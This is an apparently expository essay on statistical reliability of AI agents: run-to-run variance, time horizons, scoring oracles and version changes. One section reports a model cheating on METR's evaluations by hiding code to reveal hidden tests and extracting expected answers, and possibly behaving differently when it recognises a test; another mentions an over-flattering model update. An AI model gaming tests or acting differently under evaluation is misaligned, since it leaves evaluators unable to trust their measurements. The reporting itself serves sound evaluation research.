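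Developers can't simply switch this randomness off. When temperature, the setting that controls it, is zero, a model should always pick the most likely next fragment of text. But Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, still got different results from identical runs at that setting. They attribute this to rounding in parallel hardware and the way servers group requests, among other causes. Two runs usually diverge within the first few percent of their text, and the small difference grows into a different strategy.

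### Two agents that both score 90%

Suppose agent A always fails on the same 10% of tasks and never fails on the rest, while agent B fails 10% of the time on every task. Both score about 90% on a benchmark that runs each task once. Testers can tell them apart by repeating the tasks.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on one run | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of succeeding five times in a row on the same task | 90% | 59% |
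| Chance of at least one success in five runs | 90% | 99.999% |
| Tasks out of 100 with ten successes in ten runs | 90 | 35 |
| Tasks out of 100 with nine successes in ten runs | 0 | 39 |
| Tasks out of 100 with one to eight successes | 0 | 26 |
| Tasks out of 100 with no success | 10 | 0 |

Agent A is like an ordinary program with bugs. Suppose its failures come from ten faults, each affecting 1% of demands, and programmers remove each fault after it first causes a failure. The Goel–Okumoto model then fits well, with *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.01 per demand. After 100 demands, testers should have found 6.3 faults, and the remaining 3.7 will cause failures on 3.7% of demands. After 300 demands, half a fault remains on average.

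Agent B has no separate faults that can be removed one at a time. It fails on about ten of every hundred demands for as long as its configuration stays the same. B satisfies the first assumption because its failures are independent of one another. It violates the second because the expected number of failures grows without limit, and the third does not apply.

A growth model may not reveal the problem. If testers give B 300 demands and see 30 failures, the Goel–Okumoto model will, by chance alone, give a finite estimate of the total number of faults about half the time. In about one test in six, the failures come early enough for the model to estimate 64 or fewer faults in total, with 34 or fewer remaining, even though none of these faults exist.

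It is also harder to confirm a repair with B. Suppose a developer sees the agent fail, rewrites its instructions, and sees it succeed when the task is run again. With agent A, that is good evidence that the change worked. With B, the second run had a 90% chance of succeeding even if the change did nothing, and the developer would need 29 successes in a row to rule out, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is still 10%.

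Retrying helps B but not A. Two attempts by B both fail only 1% of the time. However, retrying helps only if something can detect the failed attempt and that attempt did no damage. It would not undo sending a customer the wrong invoice, for example.

B has a well-defined failure probability, but a count of its faults would mean very little. If we treat the random numbers behind each run as part of the input, B does the same thing whenever the task, the numbers and the arithmetic are the same, so every task has a set of random draws on which B always fails. These draws are scattered across every task, and a change that fixes some of them will probably make B fail on others.

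### How precise a score is

The difference between A and B also determines how informative a test result is. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives the uncertainty in an average score when testers draw *M* tasks at random and run each one *N* times.

Let task *i* have success probability ρᵢ. A single run of that task has variance ρᵢ(1 − ρᵢ), which is largest when success is a coin toss and zero when the result is certain. Write *W* for the average of this quantity over all tasks. The testers average *MN* runs, so luck within the runs contributes *W*/(*MN*) to the variance of the score. They have also drawn a particular set of tasks, which may be easier or harder than usual. If the success probabilities have variance *V* from task to task, that contributes *V*/*M*. The total is

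$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{V}{M} + \frac{W}{MN}$$

The standard error is the square root of this. For agent A, every ρᵢ is 0 or 1, so *W* is zero and *V* is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. For agent B, every ρᵢ is 0.9, so *V* is zero and *W* is 0.09.

| Test plan | Standard error, agent A | Standard error, agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 100 tasks, 10 runs each | 3.0 points | 0.95 points |
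| 100 tasks, 100 runs each | 3.0 points | 0.3 points |
| 1,000 tasks, 1 run each | 0.95 points | 0.95 points |

Repeating a task with A adds no information, because A does the same thing every time. With B, repeating a task is as informative as running a new one. Testers who don't know which kind of agent they have should therefore run different tasks to estimate the average score, and run at least some tasks twice to learn whether failures recur on the same tasks. With one run per task, *V* and *W* add up to the same total for both agents, so no amount of such data can distinguish A from B. With two runs per task, both runs succeed on 90% of A's tasks and 81% of B's.

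A common mistake is to treat repeated runs of the same task as independent tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ran each one 20 times. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 runs as separate tasks gave 2.5 points.

The formula assumes that the configuration is fixed, that runs on a given task are independent, and that testers drew the tasks independently from the population they care about. More runs can't correct for tasks that don't represent real use. If testers only want the agent's score on those exact tasks, the *V*/*M* term disappears, and a single run of agent A gives that score exactly.

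Raising a task's observed success rate to the fifth power overestimates, on average, its chance of five successes in a row, because the observed rate is only an estimate. For a task that succeeds in nine of ten runs, this method gives 59%. Milletarì and Kundu instead use the share of all possible groups of five runs that contain no failure, which is 50% here because the one failed run belongs to half of the groups. Testers should calculate this share for each task and then average the results. Raising the overall score to the fifth power would give 59% for agent A, whose true figure is 90%.

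### What repeated runs of real agents show

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks scored by automated tests. They combined three models with two versions of the surrounding software and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations on the full set ten times. For a given combination, the gap between the lowest and highest scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a developer could report a gain of two or three points with no real improvement.

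Temperature zero didn't reduce the variation, and it sometimes made the agent worse. With one version of the surrounding software, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) calculates that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark, and a one-point gain about 36. The standard formula gives the same numbers if the standard deviation is 1.5 points and the chance of detecting the gain is 80%.

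The variance formula can also be solved for *W* to estimate where an agent lies between A and B. When every run uses the same tasks, the variance of a single run's score is *W* divided by the number of tasks. DeepSWE-preview had a standard deviation of 1.5 points around a mean of 34.4% in its better setup, so with 500 tasks *W* is 500 × 0.015², or 0.11. The total of *V* and *W* is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.23. About half of the variance in a single result therefore comes from variation in how the agent acts, and the rest from which task it gets. For Devstral-2, a larger model that averaged 63.5%, the share from how it acts is about a quarter. These shares are rough because ten runs give a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value.

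Other researchers have counted repeated successes directly. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduced Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business workflows such as retail orders and insurance requests, and measured how often an agent would complete the same workflow 20 times in a row. The table below compares such results with how agents A and B would perform if they had the same single-run score.

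| Agent | Success on one run | Runs in a row | All succeed, measured | All succeed, if like A | All succeed, if like B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, programming | 34.4% | 5 | 15.5% | 34.4% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, programming | 63.5% | 5 | 49.1% | 63.5% | 10.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, business workflows | 66.5% | 20 | 47.5% | 66.5% | 0.03% |
| Kimi-K3, business workflows | 57.4% | 20 | 17.6% | 57.4% | under 0.01% |

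Every agent falls between the two extremes. Claude Opus 5 is closer to A because it almost always completes a large group of workflows. Kimi-K3 is only nine points behind on a single run but 30 points behind over 20 runs, because more of its successes depend on chance.

An agent's score on a single task can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on real business web applications, one model's score on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679, although the testers restored the application to the same starting state before each run.

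Training can also make an agent more reliable without extending what it can do. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on Thinkingbox. Its average success rate rose in all five business areas. In banking support it rose from 48% to 62%, with 69 of the 104 tasks improving and 28 getting worse. But the share of tasks the model solved at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed. The training mostly made it more consistent on tasks it could already do, which reduced the part of its failures that resembles B.

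### Errors within a run and links between runs

An agent can behave like B because it has a small chance of error at each step. If it takes 20 steps per task and gets each one right 99.5% of the time, it will finish about 90% of tasks without an error, whatever the task. This assumes that steps are independent and that any error is fatal.

An agent's early mistake can lead to others, but the agent can also notice a mistake and undo it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier errors raised the error rate on later steps for models that answer without reasoning first. Qwen3 was still fairly accurate after 100 turns when allowed to reason first. However, a model asked to reconsider will sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one.

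The effect of dependent failures on a reliability estimate varies with the unit of exposure. Suppose an agent opens the wrong folder and 30 of its next 100 tool calls fail as a result. If exposure is measured in tool calls, one mistake produces 30 failures, and a Poisson model, which treats them as independent, would badly understate the uncertainty. If each whole task counts as one demand, the same mistake produces a single failure. This keeps the dependence between steps within one result but gives fewer observations.

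Dependence between tasks is harder to avoid. If an agent stores the wrong address for a customer in its memory, it will get every later invoice to that customer wrong. If a search tool goes down for an hour, every task that needs it in that hour may fail. Zhao lists other links between tasks, such as shared documents and cached answers, and warns that 2,000 responses may contain much less information than 2,000 independent trials.

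For example, suppose the 2,000 responses come from 100 customers with 20 requests each, and the correlation between results for the same customer is 0.1. The usual correction divides 2,000 by 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 690 independent trials. Resetting the agent's memory before every test removes some of this dependence, but if the agent keeps its memory in real use, the test measures a different system.

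*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026; not the Xingyu Zhao cited earlier) looked for such links in the records of METR, a research organization in Berkeley that tests AI agents on software tasks. It compared runs of the same task launched at about the same time with runs launched separately. Runs launched together agreed with each other no more often than runs launched separately. However, the test was weak, with at most a 13% chance of detecting an extra correlation of 0.1.

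METR's standard analysis goes further and treats all runs as independent once the length of the task is known. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call this assumption "certainly wrong", because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Ruiqi Zhao cites their finding that an agent's repeated runs on a task all gave the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. So real agents are more like A than METR's analysis implies.

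The resemblance is only partial, because agreement can have causes other than faults. A weak model will fail an eight-hour programming task every time, and a programmer can't fix that the way they would fix the 99-line limit.

### Success against task length

A failure rate per task means little if some tasks take a minute and others a day. METR assigns each task a length, the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and reports an agent's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a very simple model fits METR's results fairly well. The agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. If *h* is its 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

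$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

This is the failure-free probability of a Poisson process with a constant rate, and *h* is its half-life. The formula follows if a task is a chain of equal steps and the agent must get every one right. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The model also predicts horizons for other success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR originally estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. *The Ineliminable Anchor* gives revised figures of about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36, so the prediction lies between the two ratios.

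In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting another analyst's finding that a Weibull curve fits the data better. This curve replaces *t*/*h* in the formula with (*t*/*h*)^*k*. The failure rate falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. The fitted *k* was below 1 for every model, at around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. The table shows the effect on an agent with a one-hour horizon.

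| | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | Falling rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task it completes 80% of the time | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Longest task it completes 90% of the time | 9 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| Longest task it completes 99% of the time | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Chance of completing a two-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Chance of completing a four-hour task | 6% | 20% |

The curves agree at one hour but differ by a factor of 17 at 99% reliability, which much useful work requires. The log-logistic curve, which METR uses, fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concluded that nobody knows which curve is right.

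Ruiqi Zhao objects that none of these curves can show what happens within a task. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on each task, with a half-life of ten minutes on the hard half of the tasks and ten hours on the easy half. Its overall success rate will be 74% on ten-minute tasks, 47% on one-hour tasks and 44% on two-hour tasks. The curve levels off as though the agent became more reliable over time, but it does so because nearly all the successes on longer tasks are on easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. The same effect caused errors in the Goel–Okumoto model when a program had both active and quiet faults.

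Repeated runs can help to separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally hard two-hour task, so the chance that both runs succeed should equal the single-run success rate at two hours, which is 44% in the example. If the rate rises within a task, that chance should equal the single-run success rate at some length shorter than two hours. For agent A, whose runs always agree, that length is exactly one hour.

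For a typical leading model in METR's records, Ruiqi Zhao's estimates imply a matching length of 1.3 to 1.4 hours. He found no model whose failure rate clearly falls during a task. For the five leading models in METR's older set of results, the rate seemed to rise, even when he compared only runs launched separately. In the newer set, the finding disappears if he uses only tasks that METR timed people doing, not those whose length an expert estimated.

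The result also depends on assumptions that he couldn't check, such as that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. An apparently rising rate could mean that errors compound, or that human time is a poor measure of difficulty for a machine. Nguyen and Fithian found evidence for the second explanation. In METR's data, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI models than tasks that take two minutes, but outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length.

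Human time is an unreliable unit of exposure. A program has twice as much opportunity to fail in two hours of processor time as in one, but nobody has shown that an agent has twice as much opportunity to fail on work that would take a human two hours as on work that would take one.

### Who decides what counts as a success

All of these estimates rely on an oracle, and its errors can make one kind of agent look like the other. Suppose agent A succeeds on a task every time, but the oracle marks 5% of good answers as failures at random. The chance of ten passes in ten runs falls to about 60%, and A begins to look like B. If the oracle instead always misses the same fault, such as a missing invoice line, its verdicts will agree across runs and the error will stay hidden.

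A disagreement over scoring can matter more than the choice of statistical model. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways from the same runs.

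| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

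Each rule measures something different. METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure fits the definition of failure as not delivering the required service, because a customer who wants working software hasn't received it if the program only passes the tests. But the rule may underestimate what the model could do if it tried the task honestly. Leaving the runs out avoids guessing, but it discards the evidence on several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting cheating as success measures how good the model is at getting past the scorer. In real use there may be no scorer, and the model might do the work properly or find some other shortcut.

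METR also thinks that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. If so, the wording, the agent's behavior and the oracle are not separate sources of uncertainty, because changing the prompt changes how often the oracle has to make this difficult decision.

### Whether the old concepts still apply

Xingyu Zhao thinks the concepts of software reliability remain valid for language models, although the modelling "becomes much harder". He compares estimating the reliability of a coin, safety-critical software, an image classifier, a self-driving car and a language model service. Each estimate needs a definition of failure, a unit of exposure, an oracle and a view on whether the trials are independent. Language models make nearly all of these harder at once, but he thinks none of the difficulties is unique to them.

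In his example of a billing service, the developer accepts a version only if the upper 95% confidence limit on serious failures per conversation is below 2.5%. If tests give an estimate of 1.8% and an upper limit of 2.9%, the developer rejects the version. The figures are invented, but the procedure would suit agent B as well as agent A, because it needs a failure probability and requires no information about faults.

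The most serious argument against his position is that an agent may recognize a test and behave differently than it would in real use. Operational testing assumes that a system treats a test input as it would treat the same input in real use, and a conventional program has no means of doing otherwise. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show considerable awareness of its situation. If an agent can tell a test from real work and acts differently, even a perfect sample of real tasks, worded as users word them and judged without error, measures only how it behaves in tests. More tests would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the failure rate in service.

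A defender of Zhao could reply that the signs that reveal a test are part of the input. The testers' profile then gives weight to inputs that never occur in use, and the remedy is to remove the signs or observe the agent in use. This reply keeps the definition of reliability but gives up the claim that testers can always measure it before release. Zhao accepts something close to this. He says that when the available data may fit several models, the assessor should report a cautious bound or say that the evidence doesn't support the reliability claim. He also limits his argument to language model services and leaves agents for later work, because an agent's actions change the conditions it faces next.

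Zhao's position holds for reliability in the sense of a failure probability under stated conditions. It doesn't extend to the number of residual faults, which he doesn't rely on and which, for agent B, has no true value that a better model could find. Real agents lie between A and B, so testers could rerun every failed task ten times before fitting a growth curve. Failures that recur every time may come from faults that someone can find and fix, so it makes sense to count those faults. For intermittent failures, testers would estimate the rate instead.

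## Whether a failure record carries over to the next model version

A failure rate or a count of recurring faults describes one configuration of an agent. The Goel–Okumoto model assumes that every repair works and adds no new fault. If so, every earlier test result still counts after a repair, because the rest of the program hasn't changed. Developers of AI agents sometimes make such repairs, but they also replace the agent's entire model.

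### Patches and retraining

When a programmer removes the invoice program's 99-line limit, a 12-line order still goes through the same code. *Addressing Components' Evolvement and Execution Behavior to Measure Component-Based Software Reliability* uses this by calculating reliability separately for each execution path (a route through the program's components) and combining the results. When engineers upgrade a component, they re-measure only the paths that use it.

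Suppose 70% of invoices are domestic, 25% are exports and 5% are credit notes, and a programmer replaces a tax component used only for exports. The old failure probabilities still hold for domestic invoices (0.1%) and credit notes (0.4%). If new tests put the failure probability for exports at 0.8%, the overall failure probability is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 0.8% + 0.05 × 0.4%, or 0.29%.

The same method works for some parts of an agent. If 30% of its tasks use a search tool and the supplier updates the tool, the results for the other 70% should still hold, as long as the agent keeps using the tool for the same tasks. But every task uses the language model, so replacing it affects them all.

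Imperfect-debugging models don't cover an AI model's move to a new version, because they assume that a repair can fail or add a fault but doesn't change the program's other faults. In Raytheon's radar system, about one error in 45 came from an earlier repair. In the Qwen model that Milletarì and Kundu tested, further training made about two banking tasks worse for every five it improved. Some of those changes were probably due to chance, but the gap between the two rates is still very large.

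Rerunning old failures can be misleading. Suppose two versions each fail on 100 of the same 1,000 tasks, and the second version's failures are independent of the first's.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks the old version failed | 90 | 10 |
| 900 tasks the old version passed | 810 | 90 |

A developer who reruns only the 100 old failures will see 90 successes and may conclude that 90 faults are gone. The failure rate hasn't changed, because the new version also fails on 90 tasks that used to work. Rerunning the old failures is a reasonable check after a patch, but after retraining, testers also need to rerun a sample of the tasks that passed.

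Even a full comparison needs a baseline, because two runs of the same version can give different results. Agent B fails 10% of the time on every task, so two runs of it differ on 18% of tasks on average. To find out how much an update changed, testers have to compare the disagreement between versions with this baseline.

### Measuring the effect of each update

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count retraining, a revised policy or a tighter limit on what an agent may do as a repair. They do not assume that a repair works, and propose comparing the failure rate before and after each one. They would treat a system that updates itself the same way, with independent tests and a version number for each update it keeps. They also warn that evidence from an old configuration may no longer be valid, so developers should record every change and retest whatever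 it affects.

This approach doesn't require anyone to count faults, so it suits agent B as well as agent A. It does require enough failures from each version to detect a difference. If two versions have *n*₁ and *n*₂ failures over the same exposure, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between their rates is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

Testers need about 49 failures from the old version and 24 from the new one to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that an update halved the failure rate. The more reliable the agent, the more tasks this takes. If the old version fails on 2% of tasks, they need about 2,450 tasks per version, and if it fails on one in 1,000, they need about 49,000.

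### Driverless cars in California

Pan and colleagues applied their approach to driverless cars, because companies testing them on California's public roads must report every disengagement, when the car leaves autonomous mode and the human driver takes over. They used 479 disengagements that Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox reported between December 2017 and November 2019. Hong, Min and colleagues had already analysed the same events vehicle by vehicle in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021).

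The number of disengagements depends on how far the cars drive, so Pan and colleagues used miles as the exposure. For company *m* in month *t*, with *x* miles driven, the expected number of disengagements is

$$x_{mt}\,e^{\alpha_m+\beta_m t}$$

Here α sets the company's starting rate per mile and β is the trend. If β is negative, the rate falls by the same percentage every month. The table's last column extends each company's monthly trend, with its 95% margin of error, over the 24 months.

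| Company | Miles driven | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | Change over 24 months (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2,710,136 | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −72% to +28% |
| Cruise | 1,278,661 | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −90% to −69% |
| Pony AI | 190,871 | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −99.6% to −78% |
| Zoox | 97,780 | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −59% to +257% |

Waymo had the lowest disengagement rate per mile and Zoox the highest, although Waymo had the most disengagements in total and Pony AI the fewest. Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved, while Pan and colleagues could not distinguish Waymo's trend from no change. They recommend that Waymo keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. Zoox's trend was flat, but the company drove so few miles that its rate could have more than halved or more than tripled.

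The result for Waymo depends on an adjustment for irregular data. In a Poisson process, the variance of a count equals its mean, but the variance of the monthly counts was about twice the mean for Waymo and about three times the mean for Pony AI. Pan and colleagues therefore multiplied the standard errors by the square root of this ratio. This raised Waymo's standard error for β from 0.011 to 0.016, so its trend of −0.021, which had looked weakly negative, could easily be due to chance.

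An earlier analysis by Hong and colleagues found that Waymo's rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 disengagements per 1,000 miles. The two analyses give fairly similar estimates of the change, since a fall of 2.1% a month comes to about 40% over two years. They differ mainly in how much irregularity they allow for, and the later one is more cautious.

Pony AI's improvement may be weaker evidence than it appears in the table. Hong and colleagues point out that all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little. Those disengagements put the estimated starting rate at 10 per 1,000 miles, a hundred times the final rate. The growth curve may therefore reflect those two cars, or where they drove, more than the software.

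Hong and colleagues tried the Musa–Okumoto, Gompertz and Weibull curves, as well as a flexible curve with no fixed shape. The three standard curves were statistically acceptable for Waymo, Cruise and Zoox, but none followed Pony AI's record closely. For Zoox, the Musa–Okumoto model reduced to a constant rate of about 0.6 per 1,000 miles.

Neither analysis includes the software version. The curves use calendar time, so they combine the effects of all updates with any change in routes or drivers. A company that moved its cars to easier roads would show the same falling rate as one that improved its software. Comparisons between companies have a similar problem, since Cruise and Zoox were testing in San Francisco's city traffic while Waymo tested more widely.

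Disengagement counts also leave out some dangerous events. If a car does something hazardous and the driver doesn't take over, no disengagement occurs, so a more trusting driver could lower the rate without making the car any safer. Pan and colleagues also advise against combining disengagements with crashes, which are rarer and more severe, without a model of severity.

### A classifier under attack

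Some laboratory studies record what changed between versions, so a growth model can include those changes. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Faddi and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Faddi's group then attacked the network with images whose pixels they had altered slightly to cause mistakes, counted the misclassified images and measured accuracy as they retrained the network.

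Faddi and colleagues fitted growth models with covariates, which are recorded conditions that may affect the failure rate. In a common form of such a model, the failure intensity is

$$\lambda(t \mid x) = \lambda_0(t)\,e^{\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\cdots}$$

where λ₀ is an ordinary growth curve and each *x* is a condition, such as the strength of the attack. If its coefficient is 0.5, raising the attack strength by one unit multiplies the failure rate by e^0.5, or about 1.65. The covariates in the experiment included the strength and mix of the attacks and the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each training step. According to Pan and colleagues, they helped the models to follow the failure counts.

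Covariates separate the effects of changes in testing from changes in the system itself, which an ordinary growth curve would combine. If failures rise because testers used stronger attacks, the covariate accounts for the rise and the underlying curve need not change. Even if adding covariates improves the fit, it may not improve the forecast.

An ordinary growth curve would also fit the network's accuracy poorly, because accuracy fell during the attacks, then recovered and improved with retraining. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) reports that Faddi and colleagues used separate "resilience" models, which track both declines and improvements in performance. The best was a multiple linear regression in which conditions could strengthen or weaken one another's effects.

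The experiment's conditions are very different from those of an agent in use. The attacks were designed to cause mistakes, so the failure counts don't measure how often the classifier would misread ordinary images. A classifier also has no tools or memory, and its answer to one image doesn't affect its answer to the next.

### Fifteen models over two years

For agents, the closest equivalent to a series of versions is a set of models tested in the same way. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the GAIA benchmark, with 165 research tasks that need web browsing and file handling, and the airline part of τ-bench, where an agent deals with simulated customers. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors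 in the other 24.

Their twelve measures cover four areas, each scored from 0 to 1:

- Consistency asks whether repeated runs give the same outcome, use the same kinds of actions, take them in the same order and use similar amounts of time and money.
- Robustness compares accuracy under normal conditions with accuracy when tools fail, data formats change or the request is reworded.
- Predictability asks whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures, and also combines both in a single score.
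- Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and wrote five rewordings of each request. They also made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Their overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Accuracy rose much faster than the overall reliability score, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Newer models were noticeably better at judging their own confidence and broke fewer rules, but repeated runs still often gave different outcomes. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On GAIA, some of the newest models were worse at telling their successes from their failures.

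This doesn't mean that newer models fail nearly as often as old ones. Rabanser and colleagues measure qualities other than the success rate, whereas a more accurate agent has a lower failure probability by definition. Their score for outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

$$(2\hat p-1)^2$$

where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always fails scores 1, just like a task that always succeeds. If a new model solves that task in four runs out of five, its consistency score drops to 0.36, although any user would prefer the new model. Flat consistency can therefore mean that models are learning to do more tasks some of the time.

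The overall score also had limited room to rise because most models were already near the maximum for handling tool failures and changed data formats. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including the use of only two benchmarks and one set of surrounding software for each. A language model judged the safety violations.

Their results still matter to anyone replacing a model. Suppose a company lets its billing agent issue refunds without review whenever its stated confidence is above 90%. If a new model is more accurate overall but worse at recognizing its own mistakes, more of the wrong refunds could pass that threshold, so the company would have to test it again.

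Claude Opus 5 came out too late to be among the 15, and its Thinkingbox results come from a different benchmark, so they don't show whether consistency has improved since the earlier models.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

A tester can compare versions only if someone says when the version changed. Zhao cites a 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, which found substantial differences in behavior between versions of the service only months apart. Providers sometimes announce a change but keep the model's name. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade*, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to write more naturally and use fewer long lists, and in 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering.

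Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is the clearest account of unannounced changes. It describes three bugs in the software and hardware that run its Claude models. Anthropic introduced the bugs in August 2025 while making other changes.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. It began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed work between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent back there, so the failures clustered. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

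The second bug, introduced on August 25, occasionally gave a high probability to text that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third came from an attempt to improve the code that picks the next fragment of text. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for an error that sometimes dropped the most likely fragment. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper fault in the compiler (the program that translates code for the chips) that could still drop the most likely fragment.

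The third bug is a real example of one repair uncovering another fault, which the inflected S-shaped growth model allows for. All three were ordinary faults that someone could find and remove, but the language model made them look random, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The first bug was also hard to detect at the start. If it affected 0.8% of requests, it could raise the failure rate by at most 0.8 percentage points. By the figures in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, detecting a one-point change takes about 36 runs of a 500-task benchmark. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

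The chance of a bad answer also depended on which company's platform served the model. The first bug affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and less than 0.0004% on Google's. The configuration in a reliability record should therefore include the platform, the date and anything the provider discloses about how it runs the model, as well as the model's name.

Testers can also watch for changes themselves by running a fixed set of tasks every day. Suppose an agent normally succeeds on 90% of 200 such tasks. The daily score has a standard deviation of up to 2.1 points, so a fall to 80% would stand out, but a fall to 88% would not. Small changes would take weeks to detect, and the developer may have made several more by then.

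### Using old evidence for a new version

Testing every version from the beginning makes no use of what the versions have in common. Recording the version as a covariate doesn't solve this by itself, because if each version has its own coefficient, the estimate for the newest one depends only on that version's failures. To use older results, an assessor has to assume that something stays the same between versions.

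The ratio between failure rates on different tasks may stay the same from one version to the next. If long invoices have failed five times as often as short ones in every version, an assessor could test a new version mostly on short invoices and multiply their failure rate by five to estimate the rate for long ones. However, the ratio can vary between models. In reading tests by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, GPT-4o failed RACE-H questions 4.9 times as often as BoolQ questions, while the ratio was only 1.6 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.2 for Claude Haiku 3.5. Two updates of the same model might differ less than these models do, but a new base model may well change the ratio.

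An assessor can also count each old task as a fraction of a new one. Suppose the old version completed 5,000 tasks without a failure and the new one has completed 300. The table applies the approximate 3/*p* bound to the weighted total.

| Weight of each old task | Equivalent failure-free tasks | 95% limit on failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 800 | 0.38% |
| 0.5 | 2,800 | 0.11% |
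| 1 | 5,300 | 0.06% |

The weight given to the earlier version's record matters far more than the 300 new results. To justify that weight, the assessor would need to know how well earlier records predicted the failure rates of later versions. A company with only two or three previous versions can't know that with any precision.

### Growth curves across versions

Duane and Crow's reliability growth curves describe a series of designs instead of one. J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed in the 1960s that cumulative failure rates fell along a straight line when he plotted them against cumulative test time on logarithmic scales. Larry Crow later turned this into a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, with

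$$m(t)=k\,t^{\beta}, \qquad \lambda(t)=k\,\beta\,t^{\beta-1}$$

The failure intensity falls if β is below 1. The design is fixed between changes, so its actual failure rate is constant during those periods, and the smooth curve approximates a series of steps.

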